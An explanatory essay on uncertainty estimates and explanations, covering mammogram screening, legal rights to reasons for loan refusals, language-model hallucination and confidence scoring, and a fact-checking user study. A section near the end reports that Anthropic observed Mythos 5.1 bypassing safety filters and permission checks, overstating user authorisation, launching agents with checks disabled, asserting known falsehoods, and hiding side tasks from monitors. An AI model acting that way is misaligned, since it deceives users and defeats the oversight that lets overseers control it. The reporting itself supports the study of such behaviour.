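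Women have a stronger reason to ask than radiologists do. Under the Dutch scheme, the model alone would have made 19% of the decisions to recall a woman, and RSNA quotes Verboom as saying that most women prefer at least one radiologist to read their mammogram. A woman whom the model recalls will see a doctor at the next appointment, but one whom it wrongly clears will not. In the Dutch test, this would have happened to a 52-year-old woman whose cancer one of the two original radiologists had spotted. The model classified her as healthy with high certainty, so no radiologist would have seen the image unless it was in a sample that the hospital checked.

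## A refused loan: the legal right to reasons

Unlike a doctor or radiologist who uses a model's output to help decide about someone else, a loan applicant is the person the decision is about. If a lender refuses the application and reports only that its model's confidence was 93%, the applicant does not know why it was refused, whether the lender had the right data, or what would change the result. European and American law both entitle the applicant to more information than that.

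### What European law requires

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer, known in the court papers as CK, a €10-a-month contract on the basis of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. When CK asked Dun & Bradstreet how it had assessed her, it sent her a score and said that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this broke the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. A Vienna court that had to enforce the ruling asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what information would be enough, and the Court answered in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

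The Court held that CK had "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the system worked and of its result in her case. The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied so that she can understand which of her data the system used. A complex formula or a description of every step of the calculation is not enough, because CK could not be expected to follow either. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell her how far a change in her data would have changed the result.

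The Court based this on the purpose of the right. The GDPR lets people contest an automated decision, and they cannot do so effectively without understanding the reasons for it. Even a well-calibrated confidence score would not meet that standard.

The Court dealt separately with whether the data were correct. People can check this under their general right to see the personal data a company holds about them, without an explanation of the model or an uncertainty estimate. Banks in Colorado will have a similar duty from January 1, 2027, according to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026). They will have to show customers all the data that AI used to deny them a loan and give them a way to correct mistakes.

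Dun & Bradstreet had argued that its method was a trade secret. The Court ruled that a company making this argument must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see. Austria's rule that trade secrets generally override the right of access therefore conflicts with the GDPR.

The GDPR right covers only decisions based solely on automated processing. But SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026) describes an earlier judgment, from 2023, in which the same court held that an agency's credit score can be such a decision if the lender gives it a determining role. A newer consumer credit directive covers any credit assessment that involves automated processing. Borrowers can ask for a clear explanation, give their own view, and have a person review the decision. The explanation must cover the "logic and risks" of the processing.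 Those risks could be read to include the chance that the assessment is wrong, which would give borrowers a claim to an uncertainty estimate as well as to reasons. The directive has applied only since November 20, 2026, so courts have not had time to test that reading.

### Article 86 and the Digital Omnibus

When an organisation uses a high-risk AI system to make a decision about someone, Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also gives that person the right to ask for "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and for the main elements of the decision. High-risk systems include those that assess creditworthiness, though not those that detect fraud. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86* points out that the right applies even when a person made the final decision using the system's output.

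Article 86 was due to apply from August 2, 2026. Cobalt reports that an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus, came into force on July 27. It postponed the rules for high-risk systems of this kind to December 2, 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. However, SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* notes that the general date of August 2, 2026 did not change, and *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) adds that the remaining provisions began to apply then unless the Omnibus had postponed them.

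It is unclear whether Article 86 was postponed. It is in a different chapter of the Act from the requirements for high-risk systems, which suggests that it already applies. But it covers only high-risk systems, and if the rules that classify a system as high-risk do not apply until December 2027, a lender could argue that Article 86 covers nothing before then. Until someone settles this, a refused borrower has a stronger claim under the GDPR and the credit directive.

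### What American law requires

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give specific reasons for refusing credit. *Comment for 1002.9* is part of the official commentary on Regulation B, which implements the Act, and is published by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator. Under this comment, a lender must disclose the principal reasons, which must be factors it actually considered or scored. If the age of the applicant's car was one of them, the lender must disclose that even if the applicant cannot see how it relates to repaying a loan. Disclosing more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant, according to the commentary.

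Regulation B also bars lenders from telling applicants only that they failed to reach a qualifying score. A lender that reported only a confidence score would probably break the same rule.

In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the CFPB applied these requirements to complex models. It wrote that lenders may not use an algorithm so opaque that they cannot give specific and accurate reasons, and that failing to understand their own methods is no defence. In an endnote, it warned that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model. Lenders would have to check their accuracy, which might be impossible for models that are hard to interpret.

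That circular is no longer in force. The CFPB withdrew it on May 12, 2025, along with dozens of other documents listed in *Withdrawn Guidance*. In its Federal Register notice (2025), the CFPB said it wanted to reduce compliance burdens and was limiting its enforcement to what the law required. It called the withdrawal "not necessarily final".

The withdrawal did not change the Act or Regulation B, so lenders still have to give specific reasons. The CFPB amended Regulation B in April 2026, but the summary on its *Regulations and policy* page does not list any change to this duty. Lenders have lost an official statement of how the duty applies to opaque models, and they have less reason to fear that the CFPB will enforce it. Liput (2026) writes in *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* that the CFPB issued Circular 2026-03 on the same subject in May 2026, but may have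 confused it with the 2022 circular, which has a very similar number and description.

### Three ways to produce reasons

Many lenders use a scoring table to give applicants points for each factor, and approve those who reach a pass mark. To find the reasons for a refusal, the lender compares the applicant's points on each factor with an average and reports the factors with the largest shortfalls. Under the American commentary, the average can be that of applicants who only just passed or that of all applicants.

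An opaque model has no table of points, so a lender might use a feature attribution method such as Shapley values, which give each factor a share of the difference between the applicant's score and the average score. If a model just adds up points, and the average covers all applicants, a factor's Shapley value is the applicant's points for that factor minus the average points for it.

The third method is a counterfactual, the smallest change to the applicant's data that would reverse the decision. SmarterArticles credits a 2018 paper by Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell with popularising it. If x is the applicant's data and d measures the size of a change, the lender looks for the x′ that

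minimises d(x, x′), subject to score(x′) ≥ pass mark

A lender can find a counterfactual without access to the inside of the model, by changing the applicant's data and running the model again. The Court of Justice suggested a similar explanation for CK.

The three methods can name different reasons for the same refusal. In this invented example, the pass mark is 50 and the applicant scores 45:

| Factor | Applicant's data | Applicant's points | Average, those who just passed | Average, all applicants | Change worth 5 points |
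|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of credit history | 2 years | 10 | 20 | 20 | 4 years |
| Share of card limit used | 60% | 15 | 17 | 29 | 50% |
| Monthly income | $2,900 | 20 | 14 | 22 | $3,000 |
| Total | | 45 | 51 | 71 | |

- Compared with people who just passed, the applicant is 10 points short on credit history, 2 short on card use and 6 ahead on income. The main reason is a short credit history.
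- The Shapley values are −10 for credit history, −14 for card use and −2 for income. The main reason is card use.
- Any of the three changes in the last column would get the applicant to 50. As a percentage, the smallest is the rise in income, at about 3%. Card use would have to fall by about 17%, and the credit history would have to double. The counterfactual is therefore that the lender would have approved an income of $3,000.

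The first two answers differ only because they use different averages. The third depends on how the lender measures the size of a change. If the card's limit is $2,000, the applicant could also pass by paying off $200 once, which may be easier than earning another $100 every month.

All three answers describe the table accurately. The first compares the applicant with people who narrowly succeeded, the second compares them with a typical applicant, and the third gives what would have been enough. An American lender that reported only the income figure would probably break the rule against leaving out a principal reason, since the applicant's income was higher than that of people who just passed. But American lenders don't have to explain how a factor counted against someone, so a letter could list "share of card limit used" without mentioning that 50% would have been low enough.

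### Choosing an explanation when interests conflict

A lender that can choose among several accurate explanations may choose the one that suits it best. Bordt and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, argue that this makes post-hoc explanations unsuitable when the people giving and receiving them have conflicting interests. A model works with a coarse and incomplete description of a person, which limits what any explanation can mention. Even within that description, no single explanation is the true one. A lender that wants an accurate model and no disputes can therefore give explanations that neither the applicant nor an examiner can contest. Bordt and colleagues think it could do so without deliberately exploiting a particular method's weaknesses.

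Suppose the lender's record of the applicant's card use is wrong, and the true figure is 30%. An applicant who learned that card use was the main reason would probably notice the mistake. One who learned that the reason was a short credit history would have nothing to dispute, because that part of the record is correct. The income counterfactual would send them to ask their employer for a raise. (A confidence score would not reveal the mistake either.)

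The argument shows what lenders could do, not that they do it. It is also weaker when the model is transparent. The lender can still choose which factor to mention, but an examiner with the scoring table can see every point and work out all three answers. With an opaque model, an examiner can change the applicant's data and rerun the model. That would expose a false counterfactual, but it would not show which of several accurate explanations the lender should have given.

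CK's case shows that an explanation can also be wrong. The Vienna court saw clear signs that what Dun & Bradstreet had told CK did not match the facts. The score the company sent her indicated very good credit standing, but the operator had based its decision on an assessment that she could not afford €10 a month. A court-appointed expert proposed that the company also provide a list of scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the explanation against them. The Court of Justice did not give her a right to see other people's data, but an authority or court can demand such data and decide what to disclose. The Court of Justice also held that the company must explain why the two results differed.

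### Refusals that depend on the choice of model

Specific reasons can make a decision look better founded than it is. Suppose two models are equally accurate, each judging about 900 of 1,000 past applicants correctly, but they disagree on 120 of them. Each is then right in 60 of those 120 cases, so the lender's test results give it no grounds for preferring either model's answer in them. Whichever model it uses, the lender will refuse some people whom the other would have accepted, and it can give each of them accurate reasons.

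Researchers call this predictive multiplicity. Models with similar accuracy can make different decisions about the same person, and the number of people affected depends on the data and the models. The eight pneumonia models from Pittsburgh had almost the same error rates, but they may have selected different patients to send home.

To see what an uncertainty estimate could add, suppose a lender gains $1 on a loan that the borrower repays and loses $9 on one that the borrower does not. It should then refuse anyone whose risk of default is above 10%. Here are two applicants and five equally accurate models:

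| | Risk of default according to each model | Models that would refuse | Pairs of models that disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| First applicant | 31%, 29%, 33%, 30%, 32% | 5 of 5 | 0 of 10 |
| Second applicant | 7%, 12%, 9%, 14%, 13% | 3 of 5 | 6 of 10 |

A lender that happened to use the second model would refuse both applicants, and might well send them the same reasons. From the model's risk figures of 29% and 12%, the lender could tell that the second applicant was closer to the cut-off, but not that two equally good models would have approved the loan. To know that, it would need an uncertainty estimate based on disagreement between models.

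Even a single calibrated risk figure would tell the second applicant something that reasons leave out. Of 100 people with a 12% risk, about 88 would repay. The lender thought this applicant would probably repay, but refused because defaults are expensive. A letter about a short credit history could easily suggest that the lender expected a default. But lenders struggle to check such figures for the people they turn away, because they never find out whether those people would have repaid. To find out, they would have to lend to a random sample of them.

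The lender could respond to the disagreement by averaging the five models. It would still refuse the second applicant, at 11%, but the result would depend less on any one model. Or it could have a person review the application, although passing uncertain cases to people can help some groups more than others. The new European right to a human review would be more useful to borrowers if they knew that good models disagreed about their case.

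The lender could reply that every pass mark produces borderline cases, and that a refusal is not unfair just because it was close. This is reasonable when applicants can try another lender that uses a different model. The argument is much weaker if many companies buy their scores from the same agency, because one arbitrary choice of model could then lead all of them to refuse the same person.

Agreement between models does not show that a refusal was right, either, because five models given the same wrong entry in an applicant's record may all refuse the loan. Models can also agree on a refusal for different reasons. The first applicant's decision would then be stable, but the explanation would depend on which model the lender used.

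The objection by Bordt and colleagues applies to uncertainty estimates too. A lender that wanted its refusals to look reliable could train five nearly identical models and report that all five agreed. An examiner would therefore need to know how the lender chose the models, or train some independently on the same records.

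## A language model asked about something it does not know

Models for lending, screening and skin disease choose among a few fixed outputs, but a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, writes its reply as text. It will try to answer almost any question, but it can reply that it doesn't know. Someone who asks a chatbot about an obscure person mainly needs to know whether to believe the answer.

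For *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but Kalai's birthday is in the autumn. They also asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's dissertation. Each gave a different title, and none got the title or the year right. Researchers call plausible falsehoods like these hallucinations. Each reply was as specific as a correct one, so a reader could not tell from any one reply that it was a guess.

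### Why a model invents a birthday

In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of documents. It learns spelling and grammar well because they follow patterns, but no pattern predicts a person's birthday, so the documents must include it for the model to learn it.

Kalai and colleagues estimate how many birthdays a model will get wrong from the number that appear exactly once in the training text. The idea goes back to Alan Turing. A naturalist who has seen many species of butterfly only once should expect to meet more new ones, and a model whose training text mentions many birthdays only once will meet many questions about birthdays it has never seen. If 20% of birthdays appear once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least about 20% of them wrong. The exact result, which holds with a probability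 of at least 99%, is

error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

N is the number of training examples, s is the share of those examples whose question is answered only once in the training data, and m is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to a question (364 for a birthday). δ measures miscalibration. With 100 million examples, an s of 20% and perfect calibration, the error rate is at least about 18%. The theorem assumes that everything in the training text is true, so real models may do worse.

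The formula implies that a model that makes no such errors must be badly calibrated. Calibration here describes how well the model imitates its training text. Documents that mention someone's birthday usually give a date, so a model that imitates them gives one too, even if it has to pick the date almost at random. A model that always replied "I don't know" would make no errors but would imitate that text poorly. Kalai and colleagues therefore reject the view that hallucinations are inevitable. A program that looked up a fixed set of facts in a database and otherwise declined to answer would never hallucinate.

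### Tests that reward guessing

After pretraining, developers train the model further to make it helpful and truthful, and they could teach it to decline when it is unsure. Kalai and colleagues argue that the tests developers use to compare models discourage this. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Even a random guess at a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so guessing has a higher expected score than declining. Nine of the ten popular tests they checked gave no credit for admitting ignorance.

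They propose adding a confidence target t to the instructions for each question. The model should answer only if it is more than t confident. A right answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If the model's chance of being right is p, answering has an expected score of

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t.

Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions. On the other 40, one declines to answer and the other guesses, getting 4 right.

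| Confidence target | Penalty for a wrong answer | Score of the model that declines | Score of the model that guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (usual grading) | 0 | 60 | 64 |
| 50% | 1 | 60 | 28 |
| 75% | 3 | 60 | −44 |
| 90% | 9 | 60 | −260 |

(The paper gives the penalty for a 75% target as 2, but its formula gives 3.)

The mathematics shows that the usual grading rewards guessing, but not how much of the guessing in real models results from it. That depends on how far developers train or select their models to do well on such tests. New scoring rules for tests would not change a second cause, given in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025). Developers also train models on the preferences of human raters, who often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones.

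### How often recent models decline

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, runs a test of factual knowledge called *AA-Omniscience*. It subtracts wrong answers from right ones and does not penalize models for declining to answer. Scores range from −100 to 100. In the original results, the best model, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8, and only two others scored above zero. Models have since improved a great deal. In October 2026 the company removed questions that had become too easy. On the harder version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scores 54, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scores 48, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scores 46.

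Fable 5.1 gets more questions right than any other model, at 68%. But Gemini 4 Carbon guesses much less. Of the questions it does not get right, it gives a wrong answer to only 11%, and declines or gives a partial answer to the rest. From these figures one can work out roughly what each model does with 100 questions (rounded, so the rows may not add up exactly):

| | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Accuracy on full answers |
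|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59 | 5 | 37 | 93% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68 | 22 | 10 | 76% |

Fable 5.1 would be the better choice only if a wrong answer did less than about half as much harm as a right answer did good. That may be true for someone who checks every answer, but not for someone who acts on the answers without checking.

Declining often is not enough for a good score. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, gives a wrong answer to only 4% of the questions it does not get right, the lowest rate of any model. But it is not among the top three overall, so it must get fewer than half of the questions right.

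A newer model may also guess more than the one it replaces. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, reports that Mythos 5.1 declines to answer factual questions less often than Mythos 5. Mythos 5.1 gives more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score is about the same.

Some questions have no answer because the user has left something out or asked for something the model cannot do. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the system card for Anthropic's earlier Mythos Preview, older models often invented the output of a tool they didn't have. Mythos Preview avoided inventing things on 84.8% of prompts that asked for a missing capability, compared with 26.0% for Claude Opus 4.6.

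One would expect these improvements if developers had begun to penalise guessing, but that may not be the cause. The models also know more facts, which raises their net scores even if they guess as readily as before.

### Four ways to get a confidence score

Declining to answer is a yes-or-no decision, but a user may want to know how likely a birthday is to be right. *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* (Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues, 2024) compared the main ways to estimate that probability. Umang Bhatt, who led the 2021 paper that argued for uncertainty estimates, is a co-author. The models tested are now old, so the figures are mostly of historical interest, but the methods can be used with newer models.

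The simplest method uses the probabilities from which the model builds its reply. At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. On a multiple-choice question, the probability of the letter B can serve as the model's confidence in answer B. Free text is harder, because several wordings of one answer share the probability. If a model gives 15 June a 90% chance but splits it equally between "15 June", "June 15" and "15-06", each wording gets only 30%. Longer replies also tend to be less probable than short ones. Researchers often correct for length with a measure called perplexity:

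perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ log p(each token, given the earlier ones))

Here n is the number of tokens. If every token has a probability of 50%, the perplexity is 2, however long the reply is. Kapoor and colleagues found that perplexity was generally a poor predictor of whether a free-text answer was right, and that it was no better a predictor in more capable models.

A user can also ask the model. One version asks for a percentage. Another shows the model its own answer, asks whether it is true, and calculates

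confidence = P("true") / (P("true") + P("false"))

Both versions were badly calibrated on free-text questions. The percentages were better at error ranking.

The third method asks the same question several times and checks whether the answers agree. The wording may vary, so a second model sorts the answers into groups that mean the same thing. Semantic entropy measures how widely the answers are spread over those groups:

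H = −Σ P(group) × log₂ P(group)

If ten attempts at Einstein's birthday all give 14 March, in various wordings, they form one group and the entropy is 0. Ten attempts at Kalai's birthday might give one date four times, another three times, a third twice and a fourth once, for an entropy of about 1.85 bits. The spread shows that the model is guessing, although each reply looks confident by itself. But if the training text repeats a false date many times, all ten answers may give that date, and the entropy will again be 0. The method is also slow, because it requires generating all the answers and comparing them. Kapoor and colleagues used a simpler version, which measures confidence in an answer as the share of ten attempts that fall in its group. It was fairly well calibrated but weak at error ranking.

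The fourth method trains a model on graded answers. Kapoor and colleagues collected about 20,000 questions with a model's answers, marked each answer right or wrong, and trained the model to predict the mark. Training on about 1,000 examples was enough to beat the other methods. The trained models also gave lower confidence on questions that have no answer, and the training also worked on subjects it had barely covered.

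Two further tests suggest that much of the trained model's estimate comes from judging the question and the answer, as an outsider could, rather than from access to what it knows. In one, the researchers swapped the model's answers for wrong ones during training but kept the original marks, so that the model could learn only which questions it tends to get wrong. It still did surprisingly well, though clearly worse than with the real answers. In the other, they found that Mistral 7B could predict the errors of LLaMA-2 7B better than LLaMA-2 7B could predict its own. The source of the estimate is no disadvantage to a user who wants to know whether the date is right.

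Developers could also build such an estimate into the model's ordinary training. Suppose a model states a confidence q and then loses points equal to its Brier score, the squared gap between q and the result. If its true chance of being right is p, the expected loss is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²

which is lowest when q equals p. With a true chance of 30%, a model that stated 90% would lose 0.57 points on average, but one that stated 30% would lose only 0.21. Unlike the usual grading, this rule rewards the model for an accurate statement of doubt. It rewards the model equally for doubt about the wrong subjects, however, if the training questions differ from those that users ask.

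### What models say unprompted

Most people who use a chatbot see only its words. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that models hedged without being asked to in only 24.7% of their wrong answers, compared with 11.1% of their right ones. Hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time, and unhedged answers 40% of the time. A reader who used the wording to separate right answers from wrong ones would have done little better than chance (AUC 0.56).

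The study also included questions that left out who or what they were about. An everyday example would be "When was Michael Smith born?", since thousands of people have that name. When models answered such questions, they were wrong 52% of the time, and they mentioned the missing context or stated an assumption in only 27 of 471 answers. A short explanation of the doubt would show users that they needed to say which Michael Smith they meant, while a low confidence score would only make them cautious.

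### Features that respond to unfamiliar names

Researchers can also look inside a model for signs that it does not know something. A language model represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers. A sparse autoencoder, a second network, rewrites this list as a combination of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Many features correspond to something a person can name, such as sport or uncertainty.

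Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, used this method on Google's Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3.1. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They called a name known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and unknown if it got all of them wrong. Some features were active almost only for known names, including one that responded to LeBron James, *12 Angry Men* and "Yellow Submarine". Others were active almost only for unknown names, including one that responded to the invented player Wilson Brown, *20 Angry Men* and "Turquoise Submarine".

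A feature can correlate with ignorance without affecting the reply. To test for an effect, the researchers changed the features and observed how the chat version of the model replied. When they strengthened the unknown-name feature in the smallest Gemma 2 model, it declined to answer nearly all of 100 questions about unfamiliar names. The same change made it decline a question about a well-known basketball player. When they removed the feature's influence, the model declined far less often. Strengthening the known-name feature led it to invent facts about Wilson Brown. The effects were weaker in larger models.

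Ferrando and colleagues had found the features in a version of the model that had only been pretrained. Training the chat version to decline therefore seems to have used a distinction the model had already learned. The unknown-name feature also reduced the model's attention to the name at the stage where it normally retrieves facts about a person.

The model expressed little of this in words. When the researchers asked whether it was sure it knew a name, it tended towards "yes" even for names it did not know, and changing the features shifted its answers only slightly.

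### A default of declining

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) traced a similar question through Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model. They asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, using a name unfamiliar to the model. The model wrote that Batkin plays pickleball when it was only continuing a text, but as a chatbot it apologised and said it could find no definite record of such a person.

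They built a copy of parts of the network out of 30 million features and traced which features influenced which others. The copy suggests that the model handles the question roughly as follows:

1. A group of "can't answer" features is active by default whenever a user asks the chatbot something.
2. An unfamiliar name activates further features that strengthen them.
3. A familiar name, such as Michael Jordan, activates "known answer" features that suppress them.
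4. If nothing suppresses the "can't answer" features, they outweigh the features that push the model to name a sport, and it declines.

The copy is imperfect, so the researchers tested the account by changing features in the original model.

| Question | Change | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Michael Batkin's sport | None | Declines |
| Michael Batkin's sport | Strengthen "known answer" features | Names a seemingly random sport, in one case chess |
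| Michael Jordan's sport | None | Basketball |
| Michael Jordan's sport | Weaken "known answer" features | Sometimes a word such as "Hypothetical" |
| Michael Jordan's sport | Strengthen unfamiliar-name features | Does not decline |
| A paper by Andrej Karpathy | None | Names a famous paper by other people |
| A paper by Andrej Karpathy | Greatly weaken "known answer" features | Declines |

Most of the results fit the account, but the fifth row does not. The researchers also had to make very large changes to get interesting effects, and they think they found only part of the mechanism.

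The last two rows explain a real hallucination. Karpathy is a well-known AI researcher, so his name weakly activated some of the "known answer" features. That was enough to stop the model from declining, and it named a plausible paper even though it evidently could not recall one by him. When asked about a paper by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher and one of the study's authors, the model declined.

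A confidence score might have shown the user that the Karpathy answer was doubtful, but it would not have shown a developer what had gone wrong. The circuit suggests a specific weakness, that a familiar name can lead the model to answer even when it lacks the information. Developers could try training it on obscure questions about famous people. Lindsey and colleagues don't report trying this, so any practical benefit is still speculative.

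### From features to detectors

If a model contains a signal that it doesn't know something, reading that signal might give a better warning than anything in its output. The evidence for this is thin so far. Ferrando and colleagues looked for features that predicted, before the model had written an answer, whether the answer would be wrong. The best feature in a small Gemma model had an AUC of 0.73.

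Output-based methods have done about as well elsewhere. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, took confidence scores from the output probabilities of three models and got AUCs between 0.75 and 0.78. The models and questions were different, so the figures don't show which approach is better, but they don't suggest that the internal feature has an advantage.

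For a more direct comparison, Kapoor and colleagues trained a small network to predict a model's errors from its internal numbers, without changing the model. On multiple-choice questions, the network did better than output-based methods that need no training. On free-text questions, training the model itself to judge its answers worked better than the small network. A network that used a general-purpose numerical summary of the text, made by a different program, did about as well as the one that used the model's internal numbers. The internal numbers may therefore have added little beyond what could be inferred from the text.

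Not every feature with a suitable label measures knowledge. A post on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread reports that asking a model to play a child strengthened its "I don't know" features, even though the model knew the answer. A detector based on those features would have wrongly indicated that the model did not know it. The experiments with Batkin and Jordan show that such features can control whether a model declines to answer. But these studies have not shown that internal features are better than simpler methods at predicting which of thousands of ordinary answers are wrong.

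### What users make of the answers

Even a good internal estimate of whether a model's answer is right can't help a person who never sees it. Steyvers and colleagues showed 301 people questions with a language model's answers and explanations, and asked them to estimate how likely each answer was to be right. Some people saw multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and others saw trivia questions.

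People generally overestimated the models' accuracy and were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their AUCs were 0.59 to 0.60, compared with 0.75 to 0.78 for the models' own confidence scores. Steyvers described to UC Irvine (2025) a disconnect between what the models know and what people think they know.

In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues showed people responses that opened with a phrase such as "I am not sure" or "I am sure" and gave a long explanation, a short one or none. People had more confidence in answers with longer explanations but were no better at spotting wrong ones (the AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none). They did trust an answer less when the opening phrase expressed doubt.

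When the researchers then looked only at cases in which the phrase happened to match the model's confidence score, people's estimates were closer to the truth, and people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The researchers calculated this from existing responses, so the result does not show how people would react to a chatbot that always matched its wording to its confidence.

Better estimates did not lead to better answers. People who had to choose their own answers to the multiple-choice questions agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they disagreed, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. They could tell that an answer was doubtful, but most did not know enough to replace it. In real life they could have looked up the answer, and a warning is most useful when that is possible.

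These results seem to conflict with the LSAT experiment, in which the model's written explanations made people much more accurate. But those readers could check an answer against the question, whereas someone who doesn't already know a fact about physics or history can't confirm it from a model's explanation. The models behind these results were also much older, so their explanations may have been worse.

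Kapoor and colleagues tested confidence scores on 181 people who answered multiple-choice questions with a model's help. When the scores were informative, people followed the model more if its score was high. They largely ignored scores that the researchers had generated at random. Average accuracy was about the same with every kind of score, although the weakest participants improved. As in the income task, good scores had more effect on when people relied on the model than on how often they were right.

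### Whether a model is pursuing the aim it was given

All these methods estimate whether an answer is correct. Language models now also act on people's behalf, for example by editing files and running programs, and users need to know whether a model keeps to the aim and limits they set. Confidence cannot show this, because a model may be 99% sure that a command will finish the job, and be right, even though the user has forbidden that command.

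Anthropic reports rare cases of this kind from monitoring its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1. The model worked around safety filters or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. In very rare cases it started other AI agents with permission checks switched off. These incidents made up fewer than 0.01% of the outputs that Anthropic monitored, and it judged that the model was trying to complete the user's task, not pursuing a goal of its own. To judge this, Anthropic had to consider why the model acted as it did, and an estimate of how likely the model was to complete the task would not have helped.

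Mythos 5.1 was also more willing than recent Claude models to follow instructions to assert things it knew were false when it judged that doing so would cause little harm. An independent estimate of whether each statement was true might catch some of these falsehoods, but it would not show whether the model was mistaken, following an instruction, or misleading the user for some other reason. A developer would need a different remedy for each.

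Reading what a model writes may not show whether it knows the answer either. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was among the most capable models it has tested at controlling what appears in its written reasoning and at completing secret side tasks undetected. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

That is a reason to look at the model's internal workings. Lindsey and colleagues say their method can sometimes reveal worrying steps in a model's reasoning that its replies don't make clear. But looking for an unwanted aim is much harder than explaining the model's response to a question about Michael Batkin. The researchers knew how the model responded to that question and could look for the cause, whereas someone checking for an unwanted aim may not know which situation would bring it out. The method also gave the researchers a satisfying account of only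 about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so finding nothing suspicious would be weak evidence that the model had no unwanted aim.

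## A fact-checking assistant that explains why it is unsure

A user who learns that a chatbot is unsure of an answer may reasonably ask why. Some researchers argue that nobody should have to choose between explanations and uncertainty estimates, because a system can offer both and even explain why it is unsure.

### The case for joining the two

Tomsett, Preece and colleagues (2020) argued in *Rapid Trust Calibration through Interpretable and Uncertainty-Aware AI* that explanations help people understand what an AI system "knows", while uncertainty estimates help them understand what it does not. They were writing about military coalitions, in which an analyst may have to use a partner's unfamiliar system without time to learn where it goes wrong.

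Their example is a program that identifies enemy vehicles in camera images. In one case, the explanation shows that the program relied on a vehicle's camouflage. The analyst knows that the enemy paints different vehicles in the same patterns, so distrusts the answer. In another, the enemy has introduced a new pattern, and the program warns the analyst by reporting high epistemic uncertainty. An explanation alone might have been meaningless, because the training data contained nothing like this image.

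Tomsett and colleagues call the example "somewhat contrived", and it assumes that both tools work. In the experiments described earlier, image highlights often failed to reveal shortcuts that nobody was looking for, and detectors missed many unfamiliar inputs.

Sokol and Hüllermeier (2025), in *All You Need for Counterfactual Explainability Is Principled and Reliable Estimate*, go further and argue that uncertainty estimates and transparent models are complementary views of the same idea. They point out that an uncertainty estimate depends on the type of model. A linear model separates two classes with a straight line and, like the ReLU networks described earlier, grows more confident with distance from that line, even where it has no data. A model that can draw curves could divide the same empty region in several ways, so it should be unsure there. A user who sees only "95%" needs to know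 something about how the model works to tell whether the figure comes from data or from the assumption of a straight line.

Fan (2025) gives a more practical reason in *Integrating Explainability and Uncertainty Estimation in Medical AI*. A surgeon may want to know whether a model is unsure because it learned from too few similar patients or because the scan has a flaw, since only a flawed scan needs to be redone.

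These three papers argue for a position and do not test it on users.

### An experiment with 208 people

Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, tested explanations of uncertainty on people recruited online. Each participant saw eight claims from fact-checking websites. An assistant based on a small language model predicted whether each claim was true or false and gave its certainty as a percentage. Participants could open two source documents without leaving the page.

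The researchers randomly divided participants into three groups of about 70. All three saw the assistant's verdict and the percentage. One group also saw an explanation of the verdict, another saw an explanation of the assistant's certainty, and the third saw only a sentence that repeated the verdict and the percentage. Participants had five minutes per claim to choose between using the verdict and doing more research. The assistant's verdict was correct for half the claims.

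An earlier version of the task had asked people whether each claim was true. In trials, people concentrated on the documents and paid little attention to the assistant, so the researchers changed the question. The experiment therefore does not measure how often people judged a claim correctly. It measures whether they accepted right predictions and held back from wrong ones:

| | Certainty explained | Verdict explained | Neither |
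|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted right predictions | 71% | 76% | 73% |
| Accepted wrong predictions | 32% | 39% | 36% |
| Made the appropriate choice | 70% | 68% | 69% |

(The last row follows from the other two, counting "do more research" as the appropriate choice when the prediction was wrong.)

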